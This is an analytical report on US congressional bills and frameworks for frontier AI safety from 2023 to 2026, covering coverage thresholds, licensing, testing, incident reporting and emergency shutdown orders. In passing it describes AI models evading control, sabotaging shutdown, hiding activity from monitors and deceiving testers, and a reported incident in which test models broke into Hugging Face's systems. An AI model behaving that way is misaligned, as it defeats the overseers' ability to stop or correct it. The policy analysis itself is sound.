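# US federal bills on frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2026: licensing, testing, reporting and emergency shutdown

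## What the bills try to control, and how a bill passes or dies

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed ways to oversee the most capable AI models. Some proposals would require a company to get a government licence before releasing a model. Others rely on tests, audits or reports to a federal agency, and two House bills of July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary order a company to restrict or stop a model. None of these proposals is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, describes bills and drafts circulating in Congress without a clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final text.

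### Frontier models, training compute and model weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so a statute needs a test that a company can apply to a particular model. Each bill uses a different test.

The bills commonly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, to help define which models they cover. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies a compute threshold to models with broad training data and a wide range of uses. The copy on one sponsor's website prints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reads it as 10^26, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant. Ten thousand chips, each performing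 10^15 operations a second, would take almost four months to perform that many. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it measures capability only indirectly, because the same number of operations yields a more capable model as training methods improve.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. An order to a developer therefore affects only the copies that the developer controls, not stolen copies or ones it has published for anyone to download. The FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to the weights as a "critical safety incident".

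### The harms that sponsors name

The dangers sponsors mostly name are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The FRONTIER Act includes all three in "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

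The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, addresses loss of control more fully. It would let the government act when a model sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction or hides its activity from a monitoring system, even if the model has hurt nobody.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), this was days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Experimental OpenAI models had left their test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu said the bill was needed because "we are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer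 of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine that by most accounts the system had done what people directed it to do and had found security vulnerabilities along the way. If he is right, the case is a reason to improve computer security but little evidence that machines are escaping control. Either way, supporters of the bill point out in a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own model when something goes wrong.

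### Where the government can step in

The earliest point at which a bill can control a model is before its release. Licensing forbids an activity until a government body permits it, so the company must make its case and wait. A testing requirement can be lighter, since it need not let officials refuse a model that does badly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy. Under self-certification, the developer judges and declares that a system meets a set standard, and answers for a false declaration. All three approaches depend on using tests to predict how a model will behave once many people use it. A rule that applies only at release also doesn't cover what happens inside the company beforehand. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still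 in testing.

Other duties last as long as the model exists. The developer must publish its safety procedures, allow outside audits and report dangerous events. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, as well as from those they release. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the government licenses. A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would set a seven-day deadline for reports to the Commerce Department, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Reports and audits only give officials information, which is useful to the extent that officials have the power to act on it.

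Another control is the emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict or stop a model. The order takes effect before any court reviews it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would give the order and the company would carry it out, so the bill also requires a shutdown capability, the technical means to stop, suspend or restrict the model. The two July bills differ on when the government could act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act once it determines that a covered incident, the bill's term for a triggering event, has occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on an imminent catastrophic risk, which may mean before any harm.

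### From introduction to law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. House bills have numbers beginning with H.R., and Senate bills have numbers beginning with S. Sponsors often arrange for a colleague in the other chamber to introduce matching text. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did this in September 2026 with their bill to ban superintelligence, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

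A bill then goes to committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and to Science, Space, and Technology, which gives a second group of members the chance to change or delay it. A committee does not have to take up a bill, and most bills go no further. If the chair wants to advance one, the committee usually holds hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the floor.

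In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and a simple majority passes them. A discharge petition with 218 signatures can pull a bill out of committee, but members seldom gather that many. The Senate is slower. It can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but one objection blocks that route, and ending debate on a contested bill normally takes 60 votes. Even then, the bill may be far from passage. When the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to advance a bill on energy permitting and data centres, amendments and the vote on final passage were still ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

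Both chambers must pass identical text, and a bill can stall between them. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026. Steptoe's tracker still listed it at that stage on 3 August. The only enacted law in the tracker is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which concerns sexual images published without consent.

A provision can also become law as part of a larger bill, even if its original bill never gets a vote. In November 2026, lawmakers tried to attach limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

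The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return, in which case the bill dies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of ending debate in the Senate and well short of overriding a veto by President Trump.

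Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses, whatever its stage. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill, which gets a new number and starts again from referral. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced in November 2023, lapsed in January 2025. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that Thune and Klobuchar were working on a revised version with Senator Ted Cruz in September 2026.

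A bill's text can change. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her co-author, the California Republican Jay Obernolte.

### Bills, frameworks, drafts and executive orders

Several of the best-known proposals were never bills. A bill is text that a member has formally introduced, with a number and a committee.

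A framework describes what a law should do and leaves the drafting for later. The licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley announced in September 2023 was a framework. The National AI Charter Act of Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, is also a framework, despite its name. It would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it does not define "AI company", which a bill would almost certainly have to do. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner's framework of July 2026 proposes a SAFE AI Act under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, would lead the testing of models. An outline is much the same as a framework, and the newest was released on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara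 Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

A discussion draft has full legislative language but has not been introduced. Obernolte and Trahan released one, the 269-page Great American AI Act, in June 2026, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft places its frontier AI provisions alongside a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Obernolte said he wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before formally introducing it, Roll Call (2026) reported. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan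 AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The two texts are easy to confuse, and Crowell & Moring date the bill to June, when the draft was released.

The Senate had its own draft in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and preempt (override) state AI laws. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

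Companies also write proposals, but even a detailed one has no standing in Congress until a member introduces it. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, which Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines provision by provision. Anthropic drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by asking a federal judge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 30 November with what he called "an early outline" of legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

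The President can direct federal agencies by executive order without a vote in Congress. An order can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives him, and a later President can cancel it. President Biden issued an order on AI oversight in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Trump's June 2026 order provides for federal reviews of new frontier models, and Roll Call describes these reviews as voluntary. The accord he signed with the heads of AI companies in September is also voluntary, according to AP.

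**Main federal proposals on frontier AI safety, September 2023 to 4 December 2026**

| Date | Proposal | Form | Sponsors | Mechanism | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Framework | Blumenthal, Hawley | Licensing | New independent body |
| Nov 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Bill | Thune, Klobuchar | Self-certification | Commerce |
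| Dec 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Bill | Romney, Reed, Jerry Moran, King, Hassan | Government review before deployment | New office in Commerce |
| Sept 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Mandatory testing | Energy |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety frameworks, independent verification | Commerce |
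| By Aug 2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Bill | Nathaniel Moran | Incident reporting | Commerce |
| July 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Framework | Warner | Testing and verification | NIST |
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Bill | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Shutdown capability, incident reporting, emergency orders | Homeland Security |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits, independent verification, reporting, emergency orders | Commerce |
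| Sept 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Bill | Sanders, Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced development | New federal agency |
| Sept 2026 | Revised Senate AI safety bill | Draft | Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Not settled |
| 1 Oct 2026 | National AI Charter Act | Framework | Jayapal | Licensing by charter, approval before release | New charter authority; Congress for the largest firms |

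## Which models and companies each bill covers

Each bill defines which models and companies its duties apply to. Drafters have based these definitions on the amount of compute used in training, what the system does, the size of the developer, and what the compute would cost to rent.

### A fixed amount of compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and several later bills use the same figure. One is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced in December 2024. The bill covers models that meet this threshold, that people in the United States can use, and that are either "broadly capable, general-purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials,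 nuclear development or cyber operations.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, without the other conditions in Romney's definition. It would therefore cover a weather-forecasting model of that size, which Romney's definition would exclude.

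Neither definition exempts small companies. Under Romney's bill, anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes" a covered model is its developer, including individuals. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset to suit it to one task, and it can cost very little. A graduate student who downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it on rented chips would be a developer. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is a little narrower, because it applies only to someone who "substantially modifies" the system.

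Both bills also treat a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so they can cover the company before its model exists.

### What the system is for

The Thune-Klobuchar bill of 2023 has no compute threshold. In the version that a Senate committee reported in December 2024, the strictest category is "critical-impact" systems. An organisation must use, or intend to use, such a system to make or assist decisions about the analysis of people's biometric data without their consent, the direct management of critical infrastructure, or criminal justice. The use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. A second category, "high-impact", covers systems used to decide who gets housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance.

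This test depends on how a system is used, so a cheap program that controls part of a power grid could meet it, while the most capable chatbot would not unless somebody put it to one of the listed uses. The list doesn't include helping a user design a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended adding "advanced general-purpose AI systems" to the critical-impact definition, which would have covered frontier models regardless of use.

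### Revenue and spending tiers

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, classifies companies first by compute and then by money. Its compute threshold is also 10^26 operations, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Any entity that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". Companies in two higher tiers have heavier duties.

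| Tier | Gross revenue over the previous 36 months | AI development spending over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the research spending and revenue thresholds, and it must check whether it does on the first day of each month. A start-up that has spent $12 billion on research but had almost no revenue would stay in the bottom tier, however capable its models. But the bill's emergency orders have no revenue minimum. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, they could apply to any frontier developer, including one that only uses its model internally.

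The revenue and spending of affiliates count towards the totals, but the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by another, "through an intermediary". Statutes normally cover direct control as well. Under a literal reading, a parent that owns its AI lab directly is not an affiliate, so its revenue would not count when placing the lab in a tier. A court might well treat the omission as a drafting error and include direct owners, and Congress could fix it in a few words. The AI Kill Switch Act has a conventional definition that includes direct control.

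### What $100 million of compute buys

The AI Kill Switch Act sets dollar thresholds for both models and companies. The copy that Lieu's office prepared for the House, dated ten days before he introduced the bill, covers an AI system if the cost of the compute used to develop it would "exceed $100,000,000 at the prevailing market price of cloud computing". The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that price. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year.

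A training run of 10^26 operations could fall above or below the bill's $100 million threshold, depending on the price of chip time. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that each one performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The same model would cost $139 million to train at $2 per chip-hour and $69 million at $1, which is below the threshold.

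Actual prices are higher. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon's cloud listed reserved H100s at $5.97 an hour, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

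| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (illustration) | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $2.00 (illustration) | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $2.74 (transactions) | $190 million | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| $3.53 (median advertised) | $245 million | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| $5.97 (Amazon list price) | $415 million | 2.4 × 10^25 |

At today's prices, the Kill Switch Act has the stricter definition of a covered model. It covers models about half the size of those in the other bills, or smaller, depending on the price. The two thresholds would be equal at $1.44 an hour, slightly below the lowest rate IntuitionLabs found, $1.49.

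A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would have cost $95 million at the transaction price and $123 million at the advertised price, so the bill would cover it only if the Secretary used the advertised price. The Secretary would also have to choose which chip's price to use. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so the Secretary would have to compare the cost per operation, and the bill gives no method for doing so. The bill also doesn't specify whether to price an older model's compute at current rates or at those from the year it was trained.

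The usual worry about a dollar threshold is that as chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations and larger models escape coverage. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations and come under rules that Congress wrote for a few very large ones. In 2026, however, H100 rental prices rose 35% from January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. That increase cuts the compute that $100 million buys by about a quarter, so a dollar threshold would have covered smaller models within a single year, for reasons unrelated to danger.

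The two House bills may also count compute differently. The FRONTIER Act adds up the compute for the original training run and later modifications. The Kill Switch Act refers to compute used when a system is "developed", which could include failed runs and experiments. If it does, a model could reach that bill's threshold with a smaller final training run than the table suggests.

### Last year's revenue and models kept inside the company

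The Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue test would exclude most companies. One commentator told TechTarget that the threshold was "very, very high" and should reassure ordinary businesses that only use AI. But the test works badly for some of the companies the sponsors presumably meant to cover.

A company that releases its first large model in March 2027 would not be covered that year, however many people use the model, because it earned nothing in 2026. Coverage would begin in January 2028 at the earliest, by which time the company may have replaced the model. The revenue must also come "from such technology", and the bill has no rule for dividing up revenue from a subscription that gives customers access to several models.

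A bill could also miss a model that a company uses only internally, because no third party has access to it and it may earn no revenue. This would be a serious omission, since companies often use their newest models for their own research before releasing them.

The wording allows a broader reading for an established company. Once one product makes the company a "covered entity", the bill requires it to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That phrase could include a new model with no sales history, or an internal one, if it used enough compute. On this reading, a company with $500 million in revenue from last year's model is already covered for this year's. On the narrower reading, a company is covered only for the particular model that meets all the conditions. I think the broader reading is more natural, but a company facing an order would have good reason to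 argue for the narrower one. Under either reading, a newcomer with no earlier product is not covered until its first model meets all the conditions.

The bill's rulemaking clause is the main way to close these gaps. The Secretary must "update by rule" both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, what the technology can do, and how its weights are made available. A rule could, for example, count current revenue or drop the requirement of outside customers. But the bill does not require the Secretary to widen the definitions, and the burden on small businesses is a reason to narrow them. A company could also argue in court that abolishing the revenue test is more than an update.

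The timing matters most for emergency orders, because the power to issue them would exist from the day of enactment. Until the Secretary finished the new definitions, the original ones would determine who could receive an order. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability, by contrast, would begin with a rule due on the same 90-day schedule.

### Open weights, fine-tuned models and cheap models

Romney's bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both count an open-source release as deployment, so a company could not avoid their rules by giving a model away. The FRONTIER Act has the same effect, since it defines deployment to include making a model available for "copying". It also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that had sold access to a model and later decided to publish the weights would have to assess the risks again.

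The Kill Switch Act probably doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights, because a download is not obviously similar to a "hosted service" and free downloads bring in no direct revenue. A cloud company that hosts the same model for paying customers could be covered, because the bill applies to whoever operates a model, whether or not they built it. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and the Secretary can rewrite the bill's definitions but not that exemption. Under the Thune-Klobuchar bill, the main duties would fall on the organisation that puts a downloaded model to one of the listed uses.

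When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, at a cost of about $38 million at the October transaction price. The total exceeds the threshold of 10^26, so the result is a frontier model and the start-up is probably a frontier developer. The Act is less clear about someone who makes a trivial change to a model that was already over the threshold, since it would be odd to say that this person had "trained" a frontier model. The Kill Switch Act has no rule for adding up compute, though it does cover systems that incorporate a covered model. It would not cover the start-up anyway unless the start-up earned $500 million.

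None of the compute tests covers a dangerous model that was cheap to train. A developer can build one by using better training methods or by training a small model on a large model's answers, and the FRONTIER Act does not appear to count the large model's compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $57 million at the transaction price, which is well below every threshold, regardless of what the model could do. Only the Thune-Klobuchar test could cover it, and only if it were used for one of the listed purposes.

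Which models a bill covers over time therefore depends heavily on who can change its thresholds. Romney's bill would have the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could contribute to weapons and cyberattacks. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Secretary write a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change its thresholds without congressional approval, but only to "increase" them. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be capable of catastrophic harm, that official could not lower the threshold to cover it. The Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary do so, but companies would be unsure from one year to the next whether they were covered.

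## Licences, approvals and bans before release

American drug law is a familiar example of prior permission. A manufacturer runs trials, submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the review takes a year longer than planned. The manufacturer has to show that the drug is safe and effective.

Merger law has the opposite default. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They can then go ahead unless an agency asks for more information or persuades a court to stop them, so officials have to make the case against the deal.

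Members of Congress have proposed both arrangements for AI. The proposals also differ in who applies, what evidence the applicant submits, who decides, and by what standard.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, brought licensing to Congress's attention on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal. He recommended a new agency that would license work on models above some level of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and outside experts would audit companies' compliance. Altman wanted a threshold high enough to spare start-ups and open-source projects. He did not propose a deadline for licensing decisions or say how much risk would justify a refusal.

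The other two witnesses disagreed about the idea. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also wanted a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

Altman later turned against government approval, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring it before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he joined Amodei's call to slow development, though slowing development does not require licensing.

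Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, released their framework in September 2023. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

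These conditions mostly concern how a company works, so the licence is more like a hospital's operating licence than a drug approval. A company in good standing might be able to release several models under it, but the framework does not settle whether each new model would need its own approval. It also sets no deadline for the oversight body's decision, so an applicant would remain without a licence if the decision were slow.

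### From a licence to a veto

In April 2024 Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower framework that dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Developers would notify the government before a large training run, and each model would need a licence before release. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model could be approved for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators left open whether Commerce, Energy, a coordinating body or a new agency should run the scheme.

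Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan introduced S. 5616 in December 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, describes the bill as based on the earlier framework, but the bill drops the framework's licence requirement. Instead, a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department could prohibit a release, and the company could go ahead if the office did not act.

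The process in the U.S. Senate text would run as follows:

1. Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary who heads the office designs an evaluation and a standard rubric for judging the results. The evaluation may cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
2. A person who wants to deploy a covered model runs the evaluation, sends in the results and gives written notice.
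3. The Under Secretary may open a review, and may ask for more material. The review must end within 90 days of the date on which the Under Secretary accepts the notice.
4. If the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its deployment. The developer must hear of that finding within five days of the end of the review, along with the reasons.
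5. The developer can ask for a second review, which also has a 90-day limit, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has another 90 days.

The government would rely heavily on the company's own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supported the bill as a way "to evaluate and test frontier AI models" before deployment, as MacKenzie put it in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, but under the bill the developer runs the tests and the office mainly assesses the results. A developer that tested carelessly, or tested a weakened version of the model, might make the model look safer than it was. Officials could request more material, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

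The evaluation compares a model with a "baseline risk", which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose ten covered models already help users equally well with a dangerous laboratory procedure. An eleventh model that gives the same help adds very little danger but would still score as a large increase over the baseline, which seems unfair to its developer. Comparing each model with the last one instead would also be risky, because small increases could add up to a large one without any model failing.

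The standard also excludes some dangers that later bills address. The Under Secretary would have no grounds to ban a model that resisted shutdown or deceived its testers but gave no unusual help with the listed weapons or cyberattacks.

### What happens if the office is silent, or never hears from the company

Section 9 forbids deploying a model only if it "has been prohibited" from release by the Under Secretary under the review procedure. If the Under Secretary decides against a review or misses the 90-day limit, the developer can legally release the model as long as it has met its other duties. The bill does not require the developer to wait after giving notice. Another clause allows regulations on timelines, so the Commerce Secretary could create a waiting period, but until then a company could release a model the day after giving notice.

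A ban issued after release might still work for a model on the company's own servers, but it would come too late for a model whose weights had been published. The definition of "deploy" includes providing access, so the company would arguably deploy a hosted model again each time it served a customer.

A company that gave no notice at all would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day and a lawsuit by the Attorney General, but apparently no prison sentence for its staff. The prison term of up to ten years applies only to someone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model, and the Under Secretary can prohibit a model only after a review, which can open only after a notice is received. The lawsuit is the more serious threat to a large company, since a court could order it to withdraw the model. At the maximum rate, fines would total $365 million a year, which a company might accept if the model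 earned several billion.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill is stricter here. It forbids deployment unless the developer is complying with the bill's duties, and it sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, according to the bill's text.

S. 5616 has a smaller drafting problem. A covered model must be one that "is accessible to users in the United States", but a model awaiting its first release is not yet accessible to the public. A court would probably read the clause to include models that a company is about to make accessible, since the review would otherwise apply to almost no models.

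### Data centres, chip sellers and cloud companies

S. 5616 would also give the government some information about who has enough hardware to train a large model. Owners would have to report their name and the location of any data centre whose machines could together perform 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at their usual rated speed. At 40% of that speed, such a centre could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The owner of a centre with 20,000 of these chips would not have to report it, though the centre could finish the same run in under five months.

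Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to record each foreign customer's name, internet address, location and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and report transactions that might threaten national security. These duties would not apply to American customers, which the bill defines to include any company organised under US law. A foreign company could therefore avoid the checks by renting chips through a Delaware subsidiary, unless the seller had another reason to ask who owned the subsidiary.

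Developers would also have to follow government standards during training for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce dangerous outputs, and for protecting model weights from theft. Unlike the veto, these standards would apply even if the developer never released the model.

The bill authorises $50 million for the office, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The office could hire up to 50 employees outside normal civil service rules, which would let it offer better pay, and eight agencies would each lend it at least one person for a year or more. The staff would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Whether these resources are enough depends on how many reviews the Under Secretary opens. The office might manage well if it checked only a few new models a year, but the definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes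 a covered model, so hundreds of notices could arrive.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had published a more demanding scheme in April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It was model legislation, written in full so that a member of Congress could adopt it. According to thezvi's summary in *RTFB*, it would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, classified AI systems by risk and required permits. It also provided for hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. Monitoring makes permits easier to enforce, because an agency that tracks large groups of chips can look for developers that haven't applied. Under S. 5616, the agency would know where the largest data centres were but not what their customers were training.

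### The Sanders-Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any of these proposals. It would permanently forbid one class of AI and stop work on another until the government was ready to regulate it.

The definition of the banned systems changed during September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published when they announced the bill, included any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by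 overthrowing the federal government, whether or not it exceeds people at anything else.

The change matters because today's best models already match people at many tasks. Under the first definition, a prosecutor could argue that superintelligence was already on sale. The second makes that argument harder, but neither the summary nor the press release specifies which humans to compare models with. A model could write better legal briefs than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a domain and whether physical skills such as nursing qualify. A company would need to know these things before training a model, because the ban applies to development as well as release and the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

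Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists a system's ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to stop it. The firm treats these as part of the definition of superintelligence, but they look much more like precursors, since a system could have any one of them while being worse than people at most things. Read literally, a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover many ordinary chatbots, because a user can ask one to play a liar. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably intend something narrower.

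After the pause, companies would need permission for other advanced AI in two stages. They would submit a plan to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development, and would need final approval before public deployment. The department would write the rules with advice from a scientific board and monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist.

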